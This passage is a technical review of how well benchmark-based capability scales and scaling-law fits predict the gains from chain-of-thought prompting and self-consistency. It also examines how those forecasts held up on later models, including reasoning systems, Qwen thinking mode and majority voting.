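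The capability scores generally gave lower errors on the held-out models than curves fitted directly to training compute or parameter count. For example, OPT 66B and Llama-2 7B took similar amounts of compute to train, so a curve based on compute must give them nearly the same score on every task. Yet Llama-2 7B scores 44% on MMLU against 27% for OPT 66B, and 13% on HumanEval against 1%. Compute doesn't capture differences in the quality of the data and the training recipe. A curve based on parameter count would even rank the two models in the wrong order, because it doesn't account for Meta training OPT 66B on 180 billion tokens and Llama-2 7B on 2 trillion.

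Compute did predict the average score on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, reasonably well. Ruan and colleagues suggest that averaging over many tasks may have reduced the noise in the scores. But the compute curve still missed the Phi models, which the capability scores placed correctly.

Splitting the models by compute only roughly separates them by capability. Microsoft's Phi-2 is on the low-compute side, with 2.3 × 10²² operations, but scores 58% on MMLU and 49% on HumanEval. BLOOM 176B is on the high-compute side, with 3.9 × 10²³, and scores 31% and 12%. Part of the test is therefore interpolation. To check that the result did not depend on the choice of cutoff, the researchers varied the held-out share from 60% of the models down to 5%. On four tasks they also held out models by their accuracy on the task itself, which is closer to forecasting strong models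 from weak ones. Three capability scores gave much lower overall error than compute or size in seven of the eight combinations of task and split.

Wei, Tay and colleagues had called those four tasks emergent because scores stayed near chance until models reached a certain size. Ruan and colleagues used dozens of models instead of a handful and saw smooth S-shaped curves rather than jumps. They could often use models barely above chance to predict where performance would rise sharply. The curves fit less well on another task, transliteration into the phonetic alphabet, perhaps because none of the eight benchmarks tests anything similar. The uncertainty bands were wide on Persian question answering, where few of the weaker models beat chance.

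The number of components is also a choice. Ruan and colleagues tried one to four and chose three, partly because it gave the best predictions in most of their experiments. The held-out results therefore had some influence on the method, although choosing three components over two probably doesn't explain a large advantage over compute. Publishing their equations in May 2024, for testing on models that developers hadn't yet released, was a better safeguard.

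All these tests concern scores rather than gains, so they leave open how well the scale predicts what a technique adds.

### Modelling the family as well

Researchers can place a model on a scale built from benchmark scores only after someone has run the model on those benchmarks. They can use the scale to predict how an existing model will do on a new task, but to forecast how next year's models will do, they must first guess those models' benchmark scores.

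*Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from two things a developer decides before training, parameter count and amount of training text. It uses them to predict a few underlying skills, then uses those skills to predict performance on many benchmarks. Because the benchmarks share the same skills, the method needs fewer constants than fitting a separate curve for each. It can also be applied to hypothetical models. The paper also uses it to predict how performance changes when a model uses more computation to answer, which is closely related to elicitation.

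Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, give this approach a fuller statistical treatment. For each skill, they write

skill = u + c₁ log s + c₂ log t + c₃ (log s)(log t)

where s is the number of parameters and t the number of training tokens. The term u belongs to the family and covers everything that its members share, such as data quality and architecture. The constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the same for all families. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then

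g + (1 − g) · σ(λᵀθ + d)

where θ is the list of its skills, λ says how much the benchmark draws on each one, d sets how easy the benchmark is, and g is the score from guessing. For a test with four options, g is 0.25.

Ruan and colleagues' components are unnamed and uncorrelated by construction. Cai and colleagues instead tie each skill to an "anchor" benchmark that measures only that skill. They use MATH for mathematics, IFEval for following instructions, HellaSwag for common sense, and BBH for logic and language. Using 285 models from 170 families and 12 benchmarks, they found that a standard criterion for balancing fit against complexity stopped improving much after four skills. The skills responded differently to scale, which a single compute figure would hide. Mathematics depended more on the amount of training text (a coefficient of 0.77, against 0.43 for parameters), whereas common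 sense depended more on parameters (0.84, against 0.38 for training text).

The method also produces 95% prediction intervals. Cai and colleagues tested these by withholding models including Qwen2 72B and Llama-3 70B, while keeping smaller members of the same families in the data. Nearly all of the withheld models' scores fell within the intervals. The intervals were tight on most benchmarks but wide on GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, and on MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories. Most of the width came from scatter in the scores themselves, so more precise estimates of the constants would narrow the intervals only a little.

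Cai and colleagues criticise Ruan and colleagues for using a separate scaling coefficient for each pair of model family and benchmark. They say this leads to poor fit and weak predictions, but their main text includes no head-to-head comparison to support the claim. The criticism applies mainly to predicting scores from compute. When Ruan and colleagues predict performance on a new task from observed benchmark scores, they use one curve for all families, without family-specific coefficients.

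The family term could still help someone studying a technique, because it could keep an effect of training on code from being mistaken for an effect of capability in the technique's curve. But the 285 models come from 170 families, fewer than two per family, partly because Cai and colleagues count a fine-tuned version as a separate family from its base model. With so few models in each family, they let families differ only in their starting level and leave differences in how steeply families improve to future work. A technique could well change that steepness.

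### What the components measure

Weighted sums of test scores may predict well without measuring the capabilities they are named for. In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures the trait it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, examines whether capability scores have construct validity.

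Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 BBH tasks, taken from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The first principal component always explained at least 73% of the variation in scores. In a typical run, model size alone explained about half of the variation in that component (R² = 0.53), even though the analysis was not given model size. Kearns concludes that the component is largely a proxy for size. He also objects that principal component analysis assumes the scores contain no measurement error. If some models do badly on a benchmark because of its odd answer format, that error carries over into their capability scores.

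His alternative lets model size influence several underlying capabilities and gives each task its own error term. To compare the methods, he held out one task at a time, fitted each method to the lowest 80% of that task's scores and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error on a log-odds scale was 1.156 for his model, 1.473 for principal components and 3.561 for size alone. His model did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference from principal components was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of the difference in the averages comes from one task, in which a language model is given a person's activities over a day and has to work out when they could have gone somewhere else.

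Kearns's figures thus give only weak grounds for replacing principal components. They also suggest that the first component measures more than size, since size alone predicted much worse than the components did. Ruan and colleagues want some link with size, because their method assumes that capability grows with compute within each family. The main capabilities in Kearns's model correlate with size about as strongly as the first component does.

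His worry about interpretation is harder to dismiss. In Ruan and colleagues' equation for three-digit subtraction, the largest weight is 34.3, on XWinograd, a multilingual pronoun test. The weights on HumanEval and MMLU are 20.4 and 2.2, and the weight on Winogrande, a pronoun test in English, is −8.0. It's unlikely that resolving pronouns in several languages makes models better at subtraction, or that resolving them in English makes them worse. When benchmarks rise and fall together, very different sets of weights can predict about equally well, including sets with a large positive weight on one benchmark and a negative weight on another. For the same reason, a high weight on one benchmark doesn't by itself show that a technique's gain "depends on" that benchmark.

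Ruan and colleagues reran the analysis with a method that allows only non-negative weights, which made the components easier to interpret. But these components overlapped and had no natural order of importance, so the researchers kept the original method.

### A single index, and benchmarks that run out

The simplest scale has one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the research behind Epoch AI's capabilities index, fit

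score = σ(a(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability (not its compute), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The equation resembles those exam boards use to compare candidates who took different exams.

Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, far too few for Ruan and colleagues' method of filling in missing scores. The equation doesn't fix the scale's zero point or unit, because predictions stay the same if you add a constant to every C and D, or if you double every C and D and halve every a. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its a to 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5, at its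 high reasoning setting, scores 2.65.

A single capability score cannot capture specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted, while Google's Gemini models scored higher. R² averaged 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

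A single index does have an advantage as models approach the maximum scores on existing benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU and 95.3% on HellaSwag in 2023, and tests often contain faulty questions that keep even a perfect model below 100%. Ruan and colleagues' original eight benchmarks therefore cannot rank the leading models of 2026, whose scores would bunch near the top on most of them. The Open LLM Leaderboard had the same problem and switched to six harder benchmarks in its second version. According to Kearns, that version stopped taking submissions in March 2025 because its creators considered those benchmarks obsolete too.

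To extend a scale, researchers need models that have taken both the old tests and the new ones. Suppose an old benchmark has difficulty 1, a new one has difficulty 2, and a is 4 for both. The equation then gives these scores:

| Model's capability | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 2.5 | 99.8% | 88% |
| 3.0 | 99.97% | 98% |

The old benchmark cannot separate the two strongest models, but the new one can. The model at 1.5 links the two tests. Its 88% on the old benchmark puts it half a unit above that benchmark's difficulty, and its 12% on the new one puts it half a unit below that one's, so the two difficulties are one unit apart. A model that has taken only the new test can then be placed on the old scale. In practice the fit also has to estimate *a*, so it needs more than one model that links the tests. WinoGrande can remain the zero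 point even after every new model has mastered it.

The links are weakest at the frontier. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think this has probably led them to overestimate those benchmarks' difficulty. Cai and colleagues join the leaderboard's two versions in a similar way. Of their 168 models from the first version and 215 from the second, 285 are distinct, so 98 must appear in both. They warn that the join could introduce bias if the reason a model lacks a score is related to how well it would have done.

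Principal components are harder to extend. A new set of benchmarks produces new components in new units, so a curve fitted to the old components cannot take the new scores as input. Researchers would have to run enough of the old models on the new benchmarks, then refit both the components and the curve. They would also need a new reference family for equivalent compute, since Llama-2 models would score near the floor on most tests that still challenge a frontier model.

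Any capability index assembled from published results poses another problem for studies of elicitation. Many of the scores that Ho and colleagues use come from outside sources, which generally ran different models with different scaffolds. Their list also gives some models at a particular reasoning setting, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 64,000 tokens of thinking. A model whose developer used a better scaffold would get a higher capability score, so the horizontal axis could already include part of the gain that a study is trying to measure. Ruan and colleagues largely avoid this for base models by using the same evaluation procedure for each benchmark.

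## What the fitted curves say about chain-of-thought and self-consistency

Ruan and colleagues used their capability scale to predict how much chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency would help stronger models. They chose these techniques because earlier papers had described both as needing a large model to work.

They ran the base models on GSM8K under four conditions. The first two were direct prompting and chain-of-thought prompting with eight worked examples, as in the experiments of Wei and colleagues. Both used greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable next token. In the third, self-consistency, each model wrote five chains of thought at a temperature of 0.7, which lets it sometimes choose less probable tokens. The fourth was a single chain at the same temperature, used as the baseline for self-consistency so that the comparison measures only the effect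 of voting among the five answers.

The researchers then fitted one curve per condition to the 47 models with the least training compute, leaving GSM8K out of the capability scores. The fits give the log-odds of a correct answer:

| Condition | Log-odds of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 1.09x − 4.77 |
| Chain of thought, greedy | 2.04x − 5.53 |
| One sampled chain | 1.97x − 5.58 |
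| Vote among five chains | 2.19x − 5.74 |

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of a model's Llama-2-equivalent compute, in units of 10²¹ operations. The predicted gain from a technique is the distance between two of these curves.

### From two curves to a gain

Llama-2 7B used 84 units of compute, so x = log₁₀ 84 ≈ 1.92. With direct prompting, its log-odds are 1.09 × 1.92 − 4.77, or about −2.67. The logistic function turns this into an accuracy of 6.5%. With chain-of-thought prompting, the log-odds are about −1.60 and the accuracy is 16.7%, an implied gain of about 10 points.

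The same calculation gives the other rows below. All these figures are calculated from the published fits, not measured. The gains were rounded after subtracting.

| Llama-2-equivalent compute (operations) | Direct | Chain of thought | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4 × 10²² (Llama-2 7B) | 6% | 17% | 10 | 2.9 |
| 8.4 × 10²³ (Llama-2 70B) | 17% | 61% | 44 | 7.5 |
| About 4 × 10²⁴ (largest gain) | 31% | 87% | 56 | 15 |
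| 8.4 × 10²⁵ (100 times Llama-2 70B) | 65% | 99% | 34 | 50 |

The last column compares the odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p), with and without the technique. At Llama-2 7B's level, chain-of-thought prompting raises the odds from about 0.07 to 0.20, a factor of 2.9.

### Accuracy points and log-odds

The last two columns of the table disagree about what happens to strong models. Subtracting the direct-prompting equation from the chain-of-thought equation gives

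gain in log-odds = 0.95x − 0.76

which rises without limit. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the technique's effect on the odds by e^0.95, or about 2.6. In accuracy points, the gain from the very same fits climbs to 56 and then shrinks. By the time the gain peaks, chain-of-thought accuracy is at 87% and has little room left, while direct prompting is at 31% and climbing through the steep part of its curve. From there on, extra capability adds more to the direct score than to the chain-of-thought score.

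The same pair of equations supports both the claim that chain-of-thought prompting helps stronger models more, measured in log-odds, and the claim that it eventually helps them less, measured in percentage points. Someone deciding whether the technique is worth using on GSM8K would care about percentage points. Log-odds are usually more informative about how the technique interacts with capability, because the ceiling on accuracy does not compress them.

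However, the unlimited growth is partly a product of the method. The researchers fit a straight line in log-odds for each condition, and two straight lines with different slopes always move further apart. The fitted gap in log-odds therefore could not have grown for a while and then levelled off, whatever the scores were.

The decline in points is also an extrapolation. The published equations place Qwen1.5 72B, one of the strongest models in the original collection, at about 2 × 10²⁴ operations for direct prompting and 2.5 × 10²⁴ for chain-of-thought prompting, just short of the peak. Most of the 47 models used in the fits are much weaker, so the data come from the rising side of the curve.

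At the low end, the two curves cross at x = 0.8, or about 6 × 10²¹ operations. Below that, the fits imply that chain-of-thought prompting lowers the score, but both scores are 2% or lower and differ by less than half a percentage point, which is too little for GSM8K to detect reliably.

### BIG-Bench Hard

Ruan and colleagues repeated the chain-of-thought comparison on BBH, the collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The log-odds are 1.26x − 4.87 with direct prompting and 1.62x − 5.03 with chain-of-thought prompting. At Llama-2 7B's compute, the scores are 8% and 13%, a gain of 5 points. At Llama-2 70B's compute, they are 23% and 43%, a gain of 19 points. The gain peaks at nearly 28 points, at about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and falls to 16 at a hundred times Llama-2 70B's compute.

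The shape is the same as on GSM8K, but the technique matters less. A tenfold increase in compute multiplies its effect on the odds by only 1.4, compared with 2.6 on GSM8K. This may be because GSM8K consists entirely of multi-step arithmetic problems, while BBH mixes tasks, some of which may need little written working.

A point does not mean quite the same thing on the two benchmarks. Many BBH tasks are multiple-choice, so the researchers adjusted each task's score for the accuracy expected from guessing, then averaged across tasks. If the adjustment sets guessing to 0% and a perfect score to 100%, as is usual, a 19-point gain on a task with four options corresponds to about 14 points of raw accuracy. Averaging also hides differences between tasks, since a 19-point gain could come from moderate improvements on every task or from large improvements on half the tasks and none on the rest.

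### The smaller gain from voting

On GSM8K, the predicted benefit of self-consistency depends on the baseline:

| Llama-2-equivalent compute (operations) | Vote among five chains | Gain over one sampled chain | Gain over greedy chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4 × 10²² | 18% | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| 8.4 × 10²³ | 66% | 11.5 | 5.3 |
| About 4 × 10²⁴ | 90% | 7.3 | 3.4 |
| 8.4 × 10²⁵ | 99% | 1.0 | 0.4 |

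These values also come from the fits. The gain from voting is more than twice as large over one sampled chain as over a greedy one, because sampling at a temperature of 0.7 lowers accuracy somewhat and part of the gain makes up for that loss. A user who already runs chain-of-thought prompting with greedy decoding should expect the smaller gain, and voting will use about five times as much computation per question.

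Both gains peak at about Llama-2 70B's level, much earlier than the gain from chain-of-thought prompting. The self-consistency vote improves on chain-of-thought accuracy, which is already around 55% to 60% at that level, so the accuracy ceiling starts to limit the gains sooner.

Ruan and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting scales much better than self-consistency. The slopes support this for self-consistency with five votes, which raises the slope only from 1.97 to 2.19, while chain-of-thought raises it from 1.09 to 2.04. But the original self-consistency experiments used 40 chains per problem, and the fits do not show how the slope would change with more than five votes.

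### The two curves have different horizontal axes

The calculations above put the same x into two equations. This is valid for Llama-2 models, whose equivalent compute should stay close to their actual training compute. For other models, equivalent compute varies between prompts just as it does between tasks. A model from another family may look like a medium-sized Llama-2 under direct prompting and a large one under chain-of-thought prompting.

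Microsoft's Phi-2 shows how much this can matter. Its benchmark scores give an equivalent compute of 0.6 × 10²⁴ operations for direct prompting and 1.3 × 10²⁴ for chain-of-thought prompting. To predict the gain for Phi-2, we have to calculate each score from its own benchmark results and then subtract. The published equations give 15% for direct prompting and 69% for chain-of-thought, a gain of 54 points. Reading both curves at 0.6 × 10²⁴ would instead give a gain of 39 points, and reading both at 1.3 × 10²⁴ would give 49.

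For Llama-2, the gains calculated from benchmark results are 9.9 points at 7B and 43.2 at 70B, close to the 10.3 and 43.7 from the curves. The table of gains therefore describes a hypothetical series of increasingly large Llama-2 models, and may be far off for a model trained on different data.

### Errors in a difference

On the 30 held-out models, the curves' root mean squared prediction error on GSM8K was 2.7 points for direct prompting, 6.9 for chain-of-thought prompting and 7.5 for the five-chain vote. Curves based on training compute had much larger errors of about 6, 19 and 19 points, respectively, although they could cover only models whose compute is known.

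Ruan and colleagues report these errors for each score but not for the gain. The typical error in the gain is smaller when the two curves tend to miss in the same direction:

(error in gain)² = a² + b² − 2rab

where a and b are the typical errors of the two curves and r is the correlation between their errors, assuming that neither curve is too high or too low on average. For chain-of-thought prompting, a is 6.9 and b is 2.7. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the gain is 7.4 points. It cannot be less than 4.2 or more than 9.6, whatever the correlation.

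That is accurate enough to show that the technique greatly helps a model like Llama-2 70B, where the predicted gain is 44 points, but not to distinguish a gain of 50 points from one of 56. The exact position of the peak is therefore uncertain, even if the equations have the right form.

The forecast for self-consistency is much weaker. Its predicted gain over greedy chain-of-thought prompting never exceeds 5.3 points. If the errors in the two forecasts, 6.9 and 7.5 points, were independent, the predicted gain would have a typical error of 10 points. The errors are probably far from independent, because a model that does unexpectedly well with one chain will usually do unexpectedly well with five. But their correlation would have to be about 0.94 to bring the error in the gain down to 2.5 points, and the published errors don't show whether it is that high.

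BBH falls in between. The typical held-out errors are 5.5 points for direct prompting and 9.8 for chain-of-thought prompting, so the error in the gain is at least 4.4 points and would be about 11 if the two errors were independent. The predicted gain at Llama-2 70B's level is 19 points. For chain-of-thought prompting, the curve based on training compute had a smaller typical error of 5.7 points, though on a somewhat smaller set of models. Capability scores therefore have a clear advantage over compute on GSM8K, but not on every task.

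Refitting the curves to fewer models also indicates which results are solid. So that such studies could test fewer models, the researchers looked for small groups that represent the whole collection well, and refitted the GSM8K curves to 12 of the 47. Where there are models nearby, the new curves imply almost the same chain-of-thought gains as before, 10 points at Llama-2 7B's compute and 45 at Llama-2 70B's. At a hundred times Llama-2 70B's compute, with no models nearby, they imply a gain of 24 points, compared with 34 from the full set.

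The refit also changes whether self-consistency appears to help stronger models more. With all 47 models, voting has a higher slope than a single chain, so its advantage in log-odds grows with capability. With 12 models, both slopes are 2.44, so the advantage stays constant.

Using four capability scores instead of three makes the chain-of-thought curve fit the 47 weaker models more closely, but raises its typical error on the held-out models from 7 points to 17. A close fit to weak models is therefore poor evidence that a curve will extrapolate.

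### Which benchmarks carry the weight

Each curve can also be written as a weighted sum of benchmark scores, and comparing the weights with and without a technique might show which abilities the technique relies on. Ruan and colleagues found that MMLU and HumanEval have much larger weights with chain-of-thought prompting. They infer that improving a model's general knowledge and coding will increase the gain from chain-of-thought, whereas improving its common sense, as measured by Winogrande, will not necessarily do so.

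The evidence for this is mixed. The paper gives the GSM8K weights twice, in a chart and in a table of equations, and the two don't match:

| Weight on | Chart: direct → chain of thought | Equation: direct → chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.13 → 2.90 | 1.53 → 5.03 |
| HumanEval | 2.34 → 3.68 | 1.92 → 2.58 |

The chart and the equation both show the weights on MMLU and HumanEval rising, but the larger increase is for HumanEval in the chart and for MMLU, by a wide margin, in the equation. The equation's weight on TruthfulQA rises from 0.16 to 1.75, which is also a larger increase than HumanEval's. On BBH, chain-of-thought prompting raises the weight on HumanEval from 3.63 to 5.62 but lowers the weight on MMLU from 1.41 to 0.84. Of the two, only HumanEval, the coding benchmark, gains weight on both tasks. This fits the earlier observation that OpenAI's code model Codex gained more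 than PaLM, though the weights are weak evidence about causes.

### Why Phi and DeepSeek-Coder start early

The researchers also converted the curves to each family's own compute scale to see when each family begins to benefit. Most families responded to chain-of-thought prompting in a similar way. The exceptions were Phi and, to a lesser degree, DeepSeek-Coder, which DeepSeek trained mainly on code. Both begin to benefit at lower compute than other families, but their gains grow more slowly as compute increases. Ruan and colleagues take this as a sign that pretraining data affects how a technique scales.

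The published GSM8K equations reproduce the pattern when applied to the models' benchmark scores. The last column gives the predicted gain for a Llama-2 model with the same training compute.

| Model | Training compute (10²¹ operations) | Direct | Chain of thought | Gain | Llama-2 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 1.2 | 8% | 38% | 31 | 0 |
| Phi-2 | 23 | 15% | 69% | 54 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 16 | 2% | 8% | 6 | 1 |
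| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 80 | 6% | 22% | 16 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 396 | 8% | 28% | 20 | 32 |

DeepSeek-Coder's gain starts early because its models are good at coding for their size. The 1.3B model scores 29% on HumanEval, more than twice Llama-2 7B's 13%. The gain then grows slowly because scores on the most heavily weighted benchmarks hardly rise. Between the 6.7B and 33B models, the MMLU score rises only from 38% to 41% and the HumanEval score from 48% to 51%. By comparison, MMLU rises from 44% to 70% between Llama-2 7B and 70B.

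Phi's gain rises from 31 points to 54 in the table, and its growth looks slow only in log-odds, where the gain rises by about 0.4 per tenfold increase in compute, compared with 0.95 for Llama-2 and 0.2 for DeepSeek-Coder. Phi's slope is also estimated from just two models, and because its training compute is understated, its gains appear to start even earlier than they did.

Part of Phi's predicted gain comes from its low score on XWinograd, the multilingual pronoun test. The chain-of-thought equation gives this test a weight of −2.39, so a lower score raises a model's predicted maths score. Phi-2 scores 53%, barely better than guessing. If it scored 75%, as Llama-2 7B does, and all its other results stayed the same, its predicted gain would fall from 54 points to 41. As with the weights for subtraction, the negative weight is unlikely to reflect a real link between pronouns and maths. Low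 XWinograd scores probably help distinguish the Phi models, which did well at maths for reasons that the other benchmarks only partly capture.

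## How the chain-of-thought predictions fared on later models

Ruan and colleagues preregistered their forecasts by publishing the formulas in May 2024, before they had results from the test models. By 1 September they had 20 new base models from eight families, including Llama-3.1 405B, Qwen2 72B and models from the Gemma 2, Yi-1.5 and DeepSeek-V2 families.

### The 2024 test

For chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency, they reported results on GSM8K. They judged the forecasts reasonable, and better than forecasts from training compute, but called those for direct prompting "a bit off". These are the typical (root mean squared) errors, in percentage points:

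| Condition | Capability scores, before the new models | Capability scores, with the new models | Training compute, with the new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 2.7 | 5.1 | 9.4 |
| Chain of thought | 6.9 | 7.7 | 21 |
| Vote among five chains | 7.5 | 8.0 | 21 |

The last two columns probably combine the new models with the held-out models from the original test. If so, the capability-score forecasts for the 20 new models alone were off by about 7 points under direct prompting and about 9 under the other two conditions. The direct-prompting forecast therefore deteriorated most. Seven points is also a large error for direct prompting, where the fitted curve gives only 17% at the level of Llama-2 70B.

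Squared errors don't show whether the new models did better or worse than forecast, but at least one strong new model probably beat its forecast under direct prompting, without any written reasoning. With the new models added, the vertical axis of the direct-prompting chart extends to 50% instead of 40%, while the fitted curve reaches only 40% at 10²⁵ operations of equivalent compute, near the top of the range. One possible reason is that developers had put more maths into pretraining. The capability scores leave out GSM8K, so they could easily miss an improvement specific to maths.

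If the forecast direct score is too low, the predicted gain is too high by the same amount. Suppose the formulas predict 30% with direct prompting and 85% with chain-of-thought prompting, and the model actually scores 37% and 85%. The gain is then 48 points instead of the predicted 55, and chain-of-thought prompting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 10 instead of 13. Checking only the chain-of-thought forecast would not reveal this error.

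The formulas could also fail on stronger models, because they cannot describe a model that solves nearly all GSM8K problems without writing out its reasoning. For a model that answered every question correctly on all seven benchmarks in the formulas, they predict a GSM8K score of 74% with direct prompting and 99% with chain-of-thought prompting, a gain of 25 points.

Ruan and colleagues had also preregistered formulas for BBH, but they showed no comparison of predicted and actual chain-of-thought gains on BBH for the new models. They made new fits for three harder tests: GPQA, the hardest MATH problems and BBH. Typical errors on the stronger models were 3 to 5 points, compared with 5 to 16 for fits to training compute. Each of these fits covers only one way of prompting, so they add evidence about predicting scores but not about predicting chain-of-thought gains.

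The 20 models were also the same kind as those in the original fit. The forecasts were never tested on the reasoning systems that followed, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

### Models that reason unprompted

The best-known measurement on newer models comes from *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. It tested eight commercial models on the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, asking each question 25 times per condition. In one condition the prompt told the model to answer directly, without any explanation or thinking, and in another to think step by step.

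| Model | Developer trained it to reason first? | Gain in average accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | +13.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | +11.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | +4.4 (not significant) |
| o4-mini | Yes | +3.1 |
| o3-mini | Yes | +2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | −3.3 |

The other two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are not reasoning systems, and their gains fell between those of GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The split between the two types is clear, though three reasoning systems are a small sample. A reasoning system probably still reasons internally when the prompt asks for an immediate answer, so the comparison may be between two kinds of reasoning. The chain-of-thought prompt also made responses take 20% to 80% longer on the reasoning systems and 35% to 600% longer on the others.

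Meincke and colleagues also counted the questions that a model answered correctly in all 25 trials. By this measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10.1 points, GPT-4o showed no significant change, and the other three ordinary models got worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 17.2 points. A model's average score can rise while this count falls, because a small drop in reliability has a large effect over 25 trials. A model that is right 99% of the time on a question has a 78% chance of answering it correctly every time, but at 97% the chance is only 47%. The prompt can therefore help on hard questions and still introduce occasional mistakes on easy ones.

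A third condition had no added instruction and no required answer format. The ordinary models then usually wrote some brief reasoning without being asked. The gains in the table come from comparing "think step by step" with an instruction not to think, so adding the phrase to a normal request would probably help less.

Work on open models supports the same conclusion. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that traditional worked examples do little for current open models, perhaps because the reasoning in the examples is simpler than what the models produce by themselves. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) warns that imposing a particular structure on a model that already writes out its steps may interfere with how it would otherwise work.

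The baseline makes an enormous difference. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) compares three models with and without written reasoning. These are the results for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | Without chain of thought | With chain of thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1% | 91.1% | +68.0 |
| MATH | 16.8% | 84.3% | +67.5 |
| MMLU | 74.1% | 78.7% | +4.6 |
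| ARC-C | 90.5% | 90.5% | 0.0 |
| HumanEval | 74.4% | 45.7% | −28.7 |

The GSM8K gain of 68 points exceeds the peak gain of about 56 points that the 2024 curves imply. On those curves, a direct score of 23% corresponds to a chain-of-thought score of about 76%, and this model scored about 15 points higher. The comparison is rough because the prompts and the type of model may differ from those of Ruan and colleagues, but it gives no sign that written reasoning has stopped helping with maths.

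On HumanEval, the other two models gained 9.1 and 23.2 points, and the paper attributes the difference to model size. The average gain across all three models was 1.2 points, which is not close to the result for any one of them.

### Thinking mode by model size

Some model families let users switch extended reasoning on and off, so researchers can measure how much it helps the same model. Alibaba's Qwen3 offers this switch at sizes from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that in thinking mode, the model reasons inside a marked block before it replies. To turn thinking off, the software inserts an empty block, and the model has learned to respond straight after it.

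The gain from this switch differs somewhat from the gain from chain-of-thought prompting, because the reply may still contain worked steps with thinking off. Training also differs between model sizes. Alibaba trained its flagship models, at 32 and 235 billion parameters, on a mixture of examples with and without thinking. The smaller models learned both modes from the flagships, partly by imitating their outputs. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives results for both modes, but in separate tables that compare thinking mode with reasoning systems and non-thinking mode with ordinary models.

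Other researchers have compared the modes directly. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) includes four sizes of the later Qwen3.5 family:

| Model | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 58.6% | 54.0% | −4.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 49.0% | 51.0% | +2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 53.4% | 67.0% | +13.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 52.0% | 64.4% | +12.4 |

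The scores suggest that thinking begins to help somewhere between 9 and 27 billion parameters, but this threshold is uncertain because most of them are close to the 50% floor for two-option questions. With thinking off, the 9B model's other statistics match those of a model that gives the same answer to every question, so we can conclude little from its 2-point gain. The results for the two larger models are more informative because thinking raises their scores well above the floor.

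Model size is ambiguous in this table because the last model uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for any one token (the "A3B" in its name). It is the largest of the four by total parameters but the smallest by active parameters. Its gain is similar to the 27B model's, so plotting gain against active parameters would give a very different shape from plotting it against total parameters.

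The pattern changes on other tasks. *IndicIFEval* (2026) tests whether models follow instructions in 14 Indian languages. Across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, thinking generally added about 5 to 8 points at every size except the smallest, where it added almost nothing. The smaller models learned to think from the flagships, which may partly explain why the gains are so similar.

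*Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) studies translation from English into formal logic. Thinking made little difference to Qwen3-8B and slightly hurt it on some tasks, while Qwen3-30B-A3B gained up to 6 points. In all three comparisons, the gain from thinking is about the same or larger for the bigger models, so none supports the idea that size alone makes thinking less useful.

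### Voting on newer models

The 2024 fits implied a small gain from self-consistency that would shrink as accuracy approached 100%. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports something similar for recent models, whose accuracy levels off after a few samples. A ceiling on accuracy would explain this. The paper also reports that in some settings accuracy falls as the number of samples grows, which a ceiling would not explain.

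Voting can lower accuracy because it amplifies whichever answer a model gives most often. Take a question on which the model hesitates between one right answer and one wrong one. If its five attempts are independent, the chance of a correct vote is:

| Chance that one attempt is right | 40% | 60% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a five-way vote is right | 32% | 68% | 94% | 99.9% |
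| Gain, in points | −8 | +8 | +14 | +5 |

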